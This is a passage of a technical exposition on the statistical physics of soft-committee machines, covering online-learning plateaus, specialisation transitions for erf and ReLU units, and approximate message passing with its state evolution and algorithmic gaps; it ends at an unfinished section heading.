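To see what this does to the overlaps, take the inner product of the update with w*ₗ and divide by N. The overlap Rₖₗ changes by ηδₖh*ₗ/N, which is tiny for a single example. Over many examples the random parts of these changes average out. With α = P/N as a measure of time, the overlaps follow the differential equations

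dRₖₗ/dα = η⟨δₖh*ₗ⟩,

dQₖₘ/dα = η⟨δₖhₘ + δₘhₖ⟩ + η²⟨δₖδₘ⟩,

where Qₖₘ = wₖ·wₘ/N is the overlap between two student units. The η² term arises because each step also moves the weights in a random direction, and these movements add to the length of the weight vectors.

The averages on the right are over h and h*, which are jointly Gaussian with the overlaps as covariances, so the equations depend on the weights only through the overlaps. For K = 3 they describe all 3N weights with 15 numbers. This works only because every example is new. If the student saw an example again, its weights would already depend on that example, and h and h* would no longer be Gaussian with these covariances.

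### The three stages of a run

Saad and Solla solved the equations for K = 3, η = 0.1 and a teacher with orthogonal weight vectors. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 0.5 on this task. The student's error quickly drops to about 0.02 and stays there for a long time. It then falls steadily to zero as each student unit aligns with its own teacher unit.

On the plateau, all the student's weight vectors are practically the same. For small η, Saad and Solla found

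Qₖₘ = 1/(2K − 1),  Rₖₗ = 1/√(K(2K − 1))

for every pair of units. Each student unit points along the teacher's total vector, and for K = 3 its overlap with every teacher unit is 0.258. The plateau error is then 0.0203, only 4% of the error of the network that outputs zero. It is so low because an erf unit is nearly linear. The linear part accounts for 3/π, or 95%, of the variance of its output, compared with 64% for a sign unit, and the total vector is enough to reproduce all the linear parts. On a task like this, a student can have a small error without having found any of the teacher's hidden units.

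A higher learning rate slightly raises the error on the plateau, because the student's weight vectors then keep random components outside the space spanned by the teacher's vectors.

### How long the plateau lasts

The plateau ends because the symmetric solution is unstable. Saad and Solla found one kind of deviation that grows: a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises by r, while its overlaps with the other K − 1 units each fall by r/(K − 1). The deviation grows as e^(ηα/τ), with

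τ = (π/2K) (2K − 1)^(1/2) (2K + 1)^(3/2),

which approaches 2πK for large K. The plateau ends when r has become comparable to the overlap R on the plateau. If r starts at r₀, this takes about

α ≈ (τ/η) ln(R/r₀)

samples per input.

For K = 3, τ is 21.7, so at η = 0.1 the deviation grows by a factor of e every 217 samples per input. Saad and Solla started their equations with overlaps of at most 10⁻¹², for which the estimate gives a plateau of about 5,700 samples per input. Random initial weights in a network with N = 1,000 would produce differences of about 0.03, and the plateau would last only about 450 samples per input. The plateau in the published curve is therefore longer than one would see in a network of ordinary size. Since r₀ shrinks only as 1/√N, making N a hundred times larger adds 500 samples per input to the plateau.

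Even 450 samples per input is far more than should be needed. The teacher's outputs here are exact real numbers, so each example gives one equation for the weights, and by this count three samples per input should be enough to determine all 3N weights. A student that takes one small step per example and then discards the example uses very little of this information.

Raising the learning rate η shortens the plateau proportionally, but above η ≈ √3π/K ≈ 5.4/K the student can no longer reach zero error. Since τ grows as K and the highest usable η shrinks as 1/K, the shortest plateau grows roughly as K² samples per input, ignoring the logarithm. This is only an estimate of the scaling, because the formula for τ assumes small η.

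The instability is consistent with the equilibrium result for large committees once we include terms of relative size 1/K. Without these terms, the unspecialised state stays metastable in equilibrium at any number of samples per weight. For an odd function such as erf, specialisation lowers the error through the cubes of the overlaps. The cube of R + r contains the term 3Rr², so even a small deviation r lowers the error, but by an amount proportional to R, which is of order 1/K on the plateau. Online learning has no entropy to overcome, so this small reduction is eventually enough for the units to specialise. In equilibrium, the reduction has to outweigh the entropic penalty for specialising, which it can do only when the number of samples per weight is of order K, so P is again of order K²N.

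### Larger students, better rules and reused examples

A student with more hidden units than the teacher does not escape the plateau sooner. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) reports that the plateau's height does not depend on the student's size, but its length grows in proportion to K. The study normalises the outputs, which effectively divides the learning rate by K. The plateau is therefore longer largely because the weights move more slowly, not because the problem is harder for a larger student.

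A student with fewer units than the teacher also passes through a plateau and specialises, but its error cannot reach zero. By Saad and Solla's formula, each missing unit adds about 0.0075 to the minimum error when K is large. This error comes from the nonlinear part of one teacher unit, because the remaining student units can reproduce the linear part. The learning rate η must also shrink during training for the student to reach the minimum. Saad and Solla found that the error fell fastest when η decreased as one over the square root of time, starting after specialisation had begun.

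Part of the plateau's length is due to backpropagation itself. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* derives the learning rule that reduces the error as fast as possible at each moment, and this rule makes the plateaus much shorter. It is a benchmark rather than a practical method, because finding the best step requires knowing the overlaps with the teacher.

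Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, studied what happens when the student takes several steps on the same examples. Their targets depend on the input through a single weighted sum h. If the target is h³ − 3h, which is uncorrelated with h and h² for Gaussian inputs, ordinary one-pass gradient descent needs about N² examples to find the right direction. Taking two steps on each batch can reduce this to about N, up to logarithmic factors, but only if the learning rate of the first step is large enough. If it is too small, the second step adds almost nothing new, and about N² examples are needed again.

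Reusing examples offers less benefit for a soft committee of fixed size, because its total vector can be detected in the linear part of the output and escaping its plateau already takes only about N ln N examples. Reuse could reduce that number by a logarithmic or constant factor, and perhaps improve its dependence on K, but could not reduce it by a factor of N.

Plateaus also occur where there is no permutation symmetry to break. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, considered an infinitely wide network whose second layer learns faster than the first by a factor of 1/ε. They proved that the network learns the constant part of a single-index target in a time of order ε ln(1/ε), and the linear part in a time of order √ε ln(1/ε). It learns the quadratic part later still. A plateau in a training curve is therefore not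 enough to show that hidden units have yet to specialise.

### Equilibrium for a fixed training set

In online learning, more training time also means more data. To separate the effects of the two, one can fix the training set and study which students are typical at a given temperature. *Phase Transitions in Soft-Committee Machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) does this for small K and describes the resulting transitions as the counterparts of the online plateaus.

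In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik (1999) then carried out the replica calculation for large K, with erf units and weight vectors of fixed length. The output now includes a factor of 1/√K, so errors no longer grow with the size of the network. They found a first-order transition from an unspecialised to a specialised state at every temperature. The unspecialised error is 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015, whatever the temperature and the number of examples. At T = 0 the error drops from this value to exactly zero at one example per weight, where the number of equations equals the number of unknowns.

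The plateau error per hidden unit is twice what Saad and Solla's formula gives for large K, because the weight vectors have fixed length. In the online calculation, the unspecialised student can shrink its weight vectors, which makes its units practically linear, so only the teacher's nonlinear parts contribute to the error. When the lengths are fixed, the student's nonlinear parts, which are unrelated to the teacher's, add an equal amount.

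### Why erf units jump and ReLU units need not

The shape of the hidden function matters most clearly at high temperature, where the free entropy per weight is

f(Δ) = ½ ln(1 − Δ²) − (α̃/T) ε(Δ).

Here Δ is again the specialised part of the overlap. The first term is the penalty for specialising, about −Δ²/2 when Δ is small. The error ε(Δ) depends on the hidden function. We can split any such function into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, choosing them so that they are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. If the part of order k has variance cₖ², then

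ε(Δ) = Σ cₖ² (1 − Δᵏ), summed over k = 2, 3, ….

The linear part is missing because the student already knows the total vector.

Like the sign function, erf has no quadratic part. The error falls by only about 0.013Δ³ at first, so the unspecialised state stays locally stable at every α̃, as it does with sign units. The student therefore has to jump to the specialised state. The same goes for tanh, and Ahr and colleagues expected their results to hold qualitatively for it.

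ReLU's quadratic part has variance 1/(4π). Its contribution to the free entropy, (α̃/T)Δ²/(4π), exceeds the penalty when α̃/T is above 2π. The unspecialised state then becomes unstable, and Δ grows continuously from zero. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) found this contrast between ReLU and sigmoidal units in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025) used a similar expansion to extend the high-temperature analysis to arbitrary hidden functions.

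The formula also shows that the transition can be discontinuous even when the function has a quadratic part. If the function also has a cubic part, the term in Δ³ favours a jump shortly before the unspecialised state becomes unstable. ReLU avoids this jump because it is the sum of h/2 and |h|/2, so its only odd part is linear.

| Large soft committee | Specialised state appears, high T | Transition, high T | Δ just after the transition, high T | Specialisation at T = 0 |
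|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf units | α̃ = 61T | α̃ = 69T | 0.76 | α̃ = 1 |
| ReLU units | α̃ = 6.3T | α̃ = 6.3T | 0 | α̃ = 0.57 |

The values at high temperature follow from the formula for f(Δ). The factor of eleven difference at the transition arises because only a small part of an erf unit's output is nonlinear. Noise in the training easily hides this part, but at T = 0 the student can use it however small it is.

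The value for ReLU at T = 0 comes from the 2026 replica calculation by Afanah and Rosenow, who give the transition as

α̃ = 2πT + (π − 2)/2.

Specialisation begins at 0.57 examples per weight, where the error is still above zero. Just above this transition, Δ grows as the square root of the distance from it, and the error falls linearly with that distance.

Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, report a transition at α ≈ 2π for ReLU units. Their α is P/(KNT), the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature, so at T = 10 the transition is at about 63 examples per weight, not 6.3. They use the annealed approximation, which is exact only at high temperature. They found nearly the same threshold for students with half or twice as many units as the teacher, as long as the teacher has far fewer units than inputs.

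In this study, unlike in online learning, the plateau is lower for larger students. With M teacher units and K student units, its height is 0.045(1 + M/K). The first term comes from the teacher's nonlinear parts and the second from the student's, which average out as K grows. When the student can shrink its weights, as in the online case, the second term is absent.

### Students that agree with each other but not with the teacher

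Pérez Ortiz and colleagues find that the ReLU transition is a jump at low temperature, while Afanah and Rosenow find a continuous transition down to T = 0. A third, memorising state probably explains much of this disagreement. In this state, two students trained on the same examples have similar hidden units because both have adapted to chance features of the training set, but these units do not resemble the teacher's.

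| State | Student units match teacher units | Units of two students match |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecialised | no | no |
| Memorising | no | yes |
| Specialised | yes | yes |

Ahr and colleagues had already seen such a state in 1999. Students in the metastable unspecialised branch of the erf committee suddenly begin to resemble one another at 6.18 examples per weight for T = 0.01, and at 139 for T = 0.1. The training error rises slightly at this point, while the error on new inputs stays the same. They warned that replica symmetry might not hold there.

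In Afanah and Rosenow's expansion for ReLU units, the unspecialised state becomes unstable towards memorising at a larger sample size than towards the teacher at any positive temperature. As T approaches 0, the two sample sizes meet at 0.57 examples per weight. The memorising state therefore becomes a serious alternative at low temperature, where their calculation disagrees with that of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, and an expansion around the unspecialised state can't determine which state prevails. The models also differ in that Afanah and Rosenow fix the length of the weight vectors, whereas Pérez Ortiz and colleagues let it vary and penalise large weights with strength λ. Neither calculation goes beyond replica symmetry, so the order of the ReLU transition at low temperature is not settled.

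The penalty λ determines which of the three states a student ends in. With few examples, a strong penalty is best because it keeps the student unspecialised and prevents memorising. Once there are enough examples to identify the teacher's units, the same penalty would prevent specialisation, so the best λ drops abruptly. It should then be as small as possible while still keeping the student out of the memorising state. In simpler models with a convex loss, the best penalty changes gradually with the amount of data. For a committee, a λ tuned on a small training set may keep the student from specialising when more data are added.

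### Gradient descent and Langevin training against the theory

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues tested their theory on networks with N = 500 and K = 10, which have 5,000 weights. They trained the networks with Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise that eventually samples from the Gibbs distribution. They started some runs from random weights and others from weights close to the teacher's.

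At T = 0.1 the results for ReLU and erf units agreed well with the replica theory for large K, although K was only 10. For erf units, runs that began near the teacher stayed specialised from the spinodal onwards, while runs from random weights remained unspecialised past the transition and specialised only at a larger sample size. The hysteresis of a first-order transition therefore also appears with smooth units and a gradient-based method.

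Near zero temperature, with λ = 0.01, the typical student memorises until the specialised state takes over. Before this transition, plain gradient descent from random weights reached the same errors as the theory's typical students, even though it has no noise and nothing forces it to sample them. It found the specialised state only after the transition, at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for erf, or roughly 11,500 and 12,500 examples. The Bayes-optimal error is already zero at 5,000 examples.

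These two values come from a single data set and one gradient-descent run per sample size, so they could easily change in larger networks or with other step sizes. The delay itself is more credible, because Langevin runs from random weights also specialise late. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suspect that gradient descent tends to find atypical students, which the theory of typical students does not cover, as Annesi and colleagues suggested for storage.

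The results differ when the teacher outputs only a sign (±1). For erf and ReLU units with a suitable loss, the theory of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues predicts that the student is specialised throughout the range of α̃ they examined, without the long plateau and jump seen with sign units. Their simulations agree with the theory, but all of them started with the student's weights near the teacher's. They therefore confirm that the specialised state exists and has the predicted accuracy, without showing whether training from random weights would reach it.

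Ahr and colleagues made a different comparison, which doesn't depend on where the transition lies. They trained a committee with N = 150 and K = 10 on 7,500 examples, drawing one at random for each step, and recorded the training error and the generalisation error at every plateau. For students from the Gibbs distribution, plotting the generalisation error at each training error gives a curve. At learning rates below about 2, the measured pairs lay close to this curve, with plateaus on the unspecialised branch in some runs and on the specialised branch in others. For the pairs to match the curve, it is enough that all students with the same training error are equally likely to occur, even if the algorithm doesn't produce a Gibbs distribution. At higher learning rates the agreement broke down, and the hidden units became strongly correlated with one another.

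The link between sample size and training time extends beyond committees. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied a simplified model of attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which words to use. When regularisation is strong and the initial weights are very small, the same curvature of the loss determines both how many examples the heads need to specialise and how long they take to do so in online learning.

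### Telling a plateau from convergence

When a training curve flattens, the student may have learned all it can, be about to specialise, or be trapped. The overlaps can distinguish these cases, but the error alone can't, because the deviation that ends Saad and Solla's plateau does not change the error at first.

When the teacher is known, one should compare the student's hidden units with the teacher's in the most favourable order. Müller, Finke and colleagues did this in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves* by maximising the average overlap between hidden units over all ways of matching them. A standard assignment algorithm finds the best match without trying every order. The result needs a baseline, because choosing the best order gives a positive value even for random weights. Chance overlaps are only about 0.03 with a thousand inputs, but these networks had eight, and two random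 vectors of that length often have a large overlap. The combined measure, which also included the output weights, rose from 0.35 with 100 examples to 0.9 with 8,000, and some of the 0.35 must be chance.

During an online run, it helps to plot the logarithm of the largest difference between a student unit's overlaps with the teacher units. On a plateau that will end, this difference grows exponentially, so the plot is a rising straight line long before the error changes noticeably. The slope gives an estimate of how much longer the plateau will last. If the line is flat, more training of the same kind probably won't help.

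Examining each restart separately shows how often training fails. If half of all runs specialise, at least one of five restarts will succeed with 97% probability. Restarts also work without a known teacher, because one can compare the students with each other. The hidden units of two specialised students match after reordering, while those of two unspecialised students do not. Students that memorise the same data also match, so one must also check the error on new inputs or compare students trained on separate data sets.

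If a run that starts near the teacher's weights keeps a much lower error than runs that start from random weights, a specialised state exists and the random starts have missed it. Müller and colleagues compared the two kinds of start. With few examples, both led to the same error, so the data did not yet support a specialised student. With many examples, random starts ended in a slightly worse local minimum.

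A run that starts near the teacher must last long enough for the student to lose the information in its starting weights. Some of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues' runs had errors below the Bayes-optimal value, probably because they were too short for this. A low error from such a start is therefore convincing only if it stays the same when the run is several times longer.

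## Calculating what an efficient algorithm reaches

When gradient descent fails to specialise, the cause may be a poor step size or too little training time. Approximate message passing (AMP) allows a cleaner comparison with the statistical optimum, because one can calculate in advance the overlaps it reaches in a large network. Many researchers also conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm does better than AMP when the student's designer knows the distribution of the teacher's weights. Aubin and colleagues derived a version of AMP for committees and used it to measure the gap between the statistical optimum and what an efficient algorithm reaches.

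### One iteration

AMP estimates the average of all possible students, weighted by their probability given the data, rather than searching for a single student that fits the examples. For each input i, it stores a vector mᵢ of the K estimated weights from that input to the hidden units, and a K × K matrix Cᵢ of the variances and covariances of these estimates. Each iteration has four steps, given here in the form that Aubin uses, with some symbols changed.

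1. Estimate the K hidden-unit sums hμ of every example μ. The estimate ωμ and its covariance Vμ are

   Vμ = (1/N) Σᵢ xμᵢ² Cᵢ,  ωμ = (1/√N) Σᵢ xμᵢ mᵢ − Vμ gμ,

   where gμ comes from step 2 of the previous iteration and starts at zero.

2. Compare the estimate with the label yμ. Without the label, hμ would be Gaussian with mean ωμ and covariance Vμ. The label excludes every combination of hidden-unit votes that leads to a different output, which shifts the mean. The rescaled shift is

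   gμ = Vμ⁻¹ (E[hμ | yμ] − ωμ).

3. Collect the evidence about each input's weights from all examples:

   Λᵢ = −(1/N) Σμ xμᵢ² ∂gμ/∂ωμ,  bᵢ = (1/√N) Σμ xμᵢ gμ + Λᵢ mᵢ.

   The table Λᵢ measures how strong the evidence is, and the vector bᵢ gives its direction.

4. Combine the evidence with the known distribution of the teacher's weights. For standard Gaussian weights, this gives

   mᵢ = (I + Λᵢ)⁻¹ bᵢ,  Cᵢ = (I + Λᵢ)⁻¹,

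   where I is the identity matrix. For binary weights, mᵢ is an average over the 2ᴷ possible combinations of +1 and −1.

The four steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The first iteration is easy to follow for K = 2, where the label can be +1, 0 or −1. Suppose all estimates start at zero, so that each hidden-unit sum has mean 0 and variance 1. A label of +1 means that both sums are positive, so each averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. A label of −1 gives −0.80. A label of 0 means that the sums have opposite signs, but it leaves both averages at zero. With Gaussian weights, every overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit then rises from 0 to α/(π + 2α), which is 0.28 at α = 2. The error, measured as half the mean-square difference, falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Because the overlaps are all equal, the student is now correlated with the sum of the teacher's two weight vectors but not with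 their difference.

### Correcting for self-influence

The term −Vμ gμ in step 1 is necessary because the weight estimates depend on the label of example μ. Using them uncorrected to predict that example's hidden-unit sums would make the prediction look better than it is, much as training error understates the error on new inputs.

In the example with α = 2, the uncorrected estimate of each sum would average 0.80 on training examples with label +1. On new examples with the same label, the average is only 0.45. The correction removes this difference of 0.35.

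The formula comes from belief propagation, which estimates each input's weights separately for each example, leaving that example out. With N = 10,000 inputs and P = 20,000 examples, this requires 200 million sets of estimates. But each example has only a small effect on any one weight. Leaving out example μ changes mᵢ by about −Cᵢ gμ xμᵢ/√N, and the combined effect of these changes on the hidden-unit sums is −Vμ gμ. AMP therefore needs only one set of estimates per input and one per example, 30,000 in total. The term Λᵢ mᵢ in step 3 corrects for the reverse effect, the influence of an input's own weights on the evidence about them.

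### The cost of the integrals

For a fixed number K of hidden units, an iteration takes time proportional to NP, the size of the data matrix, as Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*. The time grows much faster with K. For every example in every iteration, step 2 requires the mean of a K-dimensional Gaussian over all the regions that give the observed label. A grid with 20 points per dimension has 400 points for K = 2, 3.2 million for K = 5 and about 10¹³ for K = 10. Random sampling can replace the grid, but it adds noise to the estimates.

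Aubin and colleagues acknowledged that these integrals slow the algorithm for K > 2. They planned to use the large-K expansion instead, in which the sum of the votes is nearly Gaussian and the integral reduces to the tail probability of a single Gaussian variable. AMP runs in polynomial time when K stays fixed as N grows, as the theory assumes, but the 2018 version is practical only for very small committees.

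### State evolution

The correction gives ωμ the same statistical properties as the estimate for a new example. For large N, hμ and ωμ are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances depend only on q, the K × K table of overlaps between AMP's estimate and the teacher. Similarly, the evidence bᵢ equals the teacher's K weights at input i, multiplied by a table r, plus Gaussian noise with covariance r.

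These are the same two small estimation problems that make up the replica-symmetric potential. The progress of the whole algorithm therefore reduces to

r = 2α∇Ψ(q),  new q = 2∇ψ(r),

repeated once per iteration. For Gaussian weights the second equation is simply q = (I + r)⁻¹ r. These equations, called state evolution, predict the overlaps without any data set or any run of the algorithm. For K = 2 they involve two symmetric 2 × 2 tables, whether N is a thousand or a billion.

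A table q that no longer changes satisfies the equations for a stationary point of the potential. One function therefore describes both sides of the comparison. The stationary point with the highest free entropy gives the statistical optimum, and the one that the iteration reaches from an uninformed start gives the performance of AMP. To find the gap at a given sample size, one can proceed as follows:

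1. Iterate from a table close to zero, which represents a student with no information about the teacher. The iteration ends at the nearest stable fixed point.
2. Iterate from a table close to that of a perfect student. If a stable state near the teacher exists, this run finds it.
3. If the two results differ, compare their free entropies.

If both runs end at the same table, AMP reaches the optimum. If they differ but the uninformed state has the higher free entropy, AMP is still optimal, because the better state contains too few students to affect the optimum. AMP falls short of the optimum only when the informed state has the higher free entropy. Physicists call the range of sample sizes where this happens the hard phase.

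Mathematicians have proved state evolution for any fixed number of iterations as N goes to infinity. If the student's hidden units start with exactly equal overlaps, the equations keep them equal forever, so the units never specialise. In a real network, small random differences in the initial estimates can grow, as they do on the plateau of online gradient descent, but the number of iterations this takes increases with N, so the proof does not cover it.

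Troiani and colleagues proved that AMP escapes from an unstable uninformed state if it receives a small, fixed amount of additional information about the teacher. They conjecture that from a purely random start it escapes in about ln N iterations, and their simulations support this.

### Two hidden units with Gaussian weights

For K = 2 and Gaussian weights, Aubin and colleagues found that specialisation begins continuously at α ≈ 2.04. The best estimates of the two teacher units are identical until α passes this value, after which they separate and the error falls quickly. They reported no gap between AMP and the statistical optimum in this case.

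State evolution shows where the number comes from. Let d = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 be the scaled difference between the two hidden-unit sums, which has variance 1. When the label is 0, the votes disagree, so d² tends to be large. When the label is +1 or −1, the votes agree and d² tends to be small. The labels thus contain information about d², though not about the sign of d. If the student already has a slight idea of the difference between the teacher's units, this information can strengthen it. Each iteration multiplies a small overlap in this direction by

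α · ⟨(E[d² | label] − 1)²⟩,

where the expectation also takes into account what the student knows about the total vector. The units specialise once this factor exceeds 1.

If the student knew nothing about the total vector, the expected value of d² would be 1 + 2/π for a label of 0 and 1 − 2/π for the other labels. The average square of its deviation from 1 would be 4/π², and specialisation would begin at α = π²/4 ≈ 2.47. But the student knows part of the total vector, which makes each label more informative about d². Including this knowledge and solving the equations numerically raises the average square from 0.41 to 0.49 and lowers the threshold to about 2.05, in good agreement with the published value. At this threshold, all four overlaps are about 0.36, compared with a maximum of 0.5 for an unspecialised student, and the error is about 0.13.

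The higher value, 2.47, applies to the parity machine with two hidden units, which outputs the product of the votes. Its labels contain no information about the total vector, so AMP learns nothing below the threshold. Troiani and colleagues derived the exact value, π²/4, which is close to the 2.48 that Aubin and colleagues had obtained numerically.

Larger committees need more examples. For three sign units, Troiani and colleagues report specialisation at α ≈ 4.3. Their label is the sum of the three votes. A true committee outputs only the majority, which is less informative, so with K = 3 it should need at least as many examples.

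### Two hidden units with binary weights

Binary weights make a gap possible because a student can match the teacher perfectly at a finite sample size. Aubin and colleagues found that the data determine the teacher from α ≈ 1.54 onwards, but AMP recovers it exactly only from α ≈ 1.99. AMP specialises earlier, at α ≈ 1.58, but its estimates still contain errors there.

| Samples per input, α | Examples for N = 10,000 | Best possible student | Student found by AMP |
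|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.54 | Fewer than 15,400 | Unspecialised | Unspecialised |
| 1.54 to 1.58 | 15,400 to 15,800 | Exact copy of the teacher | Unspecialised |
| 1.58 to 1.99 | 15,800 to 19,900 | Exact copy of the teacher | Specialised, with errors |
| Above 1.99 | More than 19,900 | Exact copy of the teacher | Exact copy of the teacher |

With N = 10,000, the data thus determine the teacher from 15,400 examples, but AMP needs 19,900, or 29% more.

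The statistical threshold of 1.54 samples per input equals 0.77 samples per weight. This can be below the limit of one sample per weight for binary teachers with ±1 labels because the labels here can carry more than one bit. With two hidden units, the labels are +1, −1 and 0, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so each can supply up to 1.5 bits. The teacher has two bits per input, which gives a lower limit of 1.33 samples per input. The actual threshold is higher because the student can partly predict the labels before the transition, so each label supplies only about 1.3 bits on average.

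Specialisation begins earlier than with Gaussian weights because the total vector gives more information about the individual weights. At each input, the two teacher weights add up to +2, 0 or −2. A sum of +2 or −2 determines both weights. A sum of 0 means they have opposite signs, so only which one is positive remains unknown. With Gaussian weights, the sum gives no information about the difference at any input.

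The error of AMP changes continuously at 1.58 but jumps to zero at 1.99, the spinodal at which the imperfect state disappears. The statistical optimum has only one transition, from the unspecialised state to the exact solution, and skips the partly specialised state in which AMP gets stuck.

The corresponding thresholds for the parity machine are all higher:

| Threshold for K = 2 (samples per input) | Committee | Parity machine |
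|---|---|---|
| Specialisation, Gaussian weights | 2.04 | 2.48 |
| Data determine the teacher, binary weights | 1.54 | 2.00 |
| AMP specialises, binary weights | 1.58 | 2.49 |
| AMP recovers the teacher exactly, binary weights | 1.99 | 3.03 |

The parity machine's value of 2.00 exactly matches the bit-counting prediction, because its labels look random before the transition. The gap is also wider, at about one sample per input instead of 0.45, because the total vector does not help AMP.

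### How well the simulations agree

Aubin and colleagues checked state evolution by running AMP on networks with K = 2 and N = 10,000, for both Gaussian and binary weights. They started AMP from random estimates and averaged the results over ten random problems at each sample size. AMP converged every time, and the errors and overlaps closely matched the predicted curves.

The agreement supports two assumptions that the theory can't prove for a real network: that 10,000 inputs are enough to approximate the large-N limit, and that random differences are enough to start specialisation. Troiani and colleagues obtained similar agreement for the two-unit parity machine with only 500 inputs, averaging over 72 runs. The simulations only test AMP, so they can't show whether a different algorithm would close the gap. They also provide little evidence about larger committees.

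### Many hidden units

For large K, Aubin and colleagues used only state evolution, with Gaussian weights and the potential for large committees. AMP is optimal up to the statistical transition at 7.65 samples per weight, even after the specialised state appears at 7.17. Beyond the transition, the optimal error drops much lower, but AMP's error stays on the plateau at 0.28.

Near the unspecialised state, one iteration changes a small specialised overlap q_d into approximately

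0.37 α̃ q_d².

Because of the square, small overlaps shrink. With ten samples per weight, an overlap of 0.1 falls to 0.035 after one iteration and to 0.005 after two. For K = 2, the corresponding change is proportional to the overlap itself, so even the smallest difference grows if there are enough examples. In a large committee, more examples reduce the initial specialised overlap that AMP would need, but never to zero. By these equations, it is about 0.4 at ten samples per weight and about 0.06 at fifty. When N is large, a random start gives an overlap close to zero.

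The main finding of Aubin and colleagues in 2018 was the gap between what the data allow and what an efficient algorithm reaches. In the two-unit committee the gap is narrow and closes at 1.99 samples per input, but in a large committee it remains at every fixed number of samples per weight. They described the committee as the first multilayer network with realistic nonlinear units in which anyone had found such a large gap.

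The conclusion holds only while α, the number of samples per input, is much smaller than K², because the large-K equations omit smaller terms that can matter beyond that range. One of these terms is proportional to q_d rather than to its square, so it could make small overlaps grow. AMP therefore needs a number of samples per input that grows at least as fast as K². Because the result of Aubin and colleagues omits this term, it leaves open whether AMP succeeds at this scale and what the constant in front of K² is.

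The unknown constant matters for committees of moderate size. For K = 10, the statistical transition is at about 76.5 samples per input and K² is 100, which are too close for the bound to establish a gap. For K = 1,000, the transition is at about 7,650 and K² is 1,000,000, so only a very small constant could close the gap.

### Where AMP fails in practice

State evolution guarantees that AMP converges if N is infinite, the integrals are exact, the inputs are random and the student has the right model of the teacher. The guarantee does not hold for finite networks or approximate integrals, although neither caused problems in the simulations with two hidden units. With more hidden units, the integrals become harder to approximate well, and errors in gμ affect every later iteration.

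Structured inputs cause more serious problems. The self-influence correction assumes the entries of the data matrix are independent. In photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels are correlated and all brightness values are positive. According to Aubin, AMP can diverge on such inputs even when the data matrix has no unusual properties. Subtracting the mean from the inputs helps, as does damping, which replaces each new estimate with a weighted average of the new and old ones. These remedies need tuning and don't always work.

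Vector approximate message passing (VAMP) is a more robust variant with its own state evolution. It can handle correlated data matrices as long as their singular vectors point in random directions, but it requires a matrix inversion or a singular value decomposition, which takes a lot of computation for large data sets. Aubin and colleagues suggested this type of algorithm for committees with non-random inputs but did not test it.

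A wrong model of the teacher affects the algorithm through steps 2 and 4, which use the labelling rule and the distribution of the weights. If the model assumes noiseless labels, even one mislabelled example can have a large effect. Suppose that AMP estimates both sums of a two-unit committee at 3, each with a variance of 0.1, and the label is −1. Under this model, both sums must then be negative, which is extremely improbable given the estimates, so the entries of gμ are about −30, compared with ±0.8 in the first iteration. Including some label noise in the model prevents such extreme corrections.

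A wrong model also invalidates the comparison with the statistical optimum. When the model is right, AMP's estimate has the same overlap with the teacher as with itself, so two tables are enough to describe its progress. When the model is wrong, state evolution needs six. It still predicts what AMP does, but Aubin warns that its link to the replica-symmetric potential no longer holds, because replica symmetry can fail. The link does hold for a single unit trained with a convex loss.

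One can test for this problem without knowing the teacher. For weights with variance 1, the average of mᵢmᵢᵀ + Cᵢ over all inputs should equal the identity matrix. If the average is clearly different in a large network, either AMP has not converged or its uncertainty estimates are wrong.

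## How many samples efficient algorithms need as the committee grows

AMP fails on a large committee because a small specialised overlap shrinks with each iteration. Troiani and colleagues applied the same stability test to other networks, checking whether one iteration enlarges a small overlap, and used it to classify what AMP can learn when P is proportional to N.

### A test for each direction

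Let z = (z₁, …, z_K) be the teacher's hidden-unit sums for a random input. They are independent standard Gaussians, and the label y depends on the input only through them. A direction v is a combination of teacher units. For K = 3, the total vector corresponds to v = (1, 1, 1)/√3, and the difference between the first two units corresponds to v = (1, −1, 0)/√2. How hard a direction is to learn depends on what information y contains about v·z.

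| What the label reveals about v·z | Samples per input that AMP needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its average | Any positive number | Total vector of a sign committee |
| Its square, but not its average | More than a threshold α_c | All directions in a committee with units z² |
| Neither | No fixed number is enough | All directions in a parity machine with K ≥ 3 |

Troiani and colleagues call these directions trivial, easy and hard. "Easy" means only that the threshold is finite, and it can be large.

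If no direction is trivial, the threshold comes from the table G(y) = E[zzᵀ | y] − I, which records how the label changes the variances and covariances of the hidden-unit sums. One iteration turns a small overlap table M into approximately α⟨G(y) M G(y)⟩, where the average is over labels. The threshold α_c is the value of α at which some M first reproduces itself. When G(y) is the same number for every direction, this simplifies to

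1/α_c = ⟨(E[(v·z)² | y] − 1)²⟩.

In a committee with quadratic units, for example, the output is y = (z₁² + … + z_K²)/K. All units are equivalent, so the expected value of each zₖ² given y is y. The right-hand side is then the variance of y, which is 2/K. The threshold is therefore α_c = K/2, so a committee with ten units needs five samples per input.

In the parity machine with K = 3, the label gives no information about the first two signs, because the third is equally likely to be positive or negative. G(y) is therefore zero, and a tiny overlap disappears at every α. But if the output is the product z₁z₂z₃ rather than only its sign, the product's size gives some information about the size of each factor, and the threshold is 3.7 samples per input.

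### Why the total vector comes first

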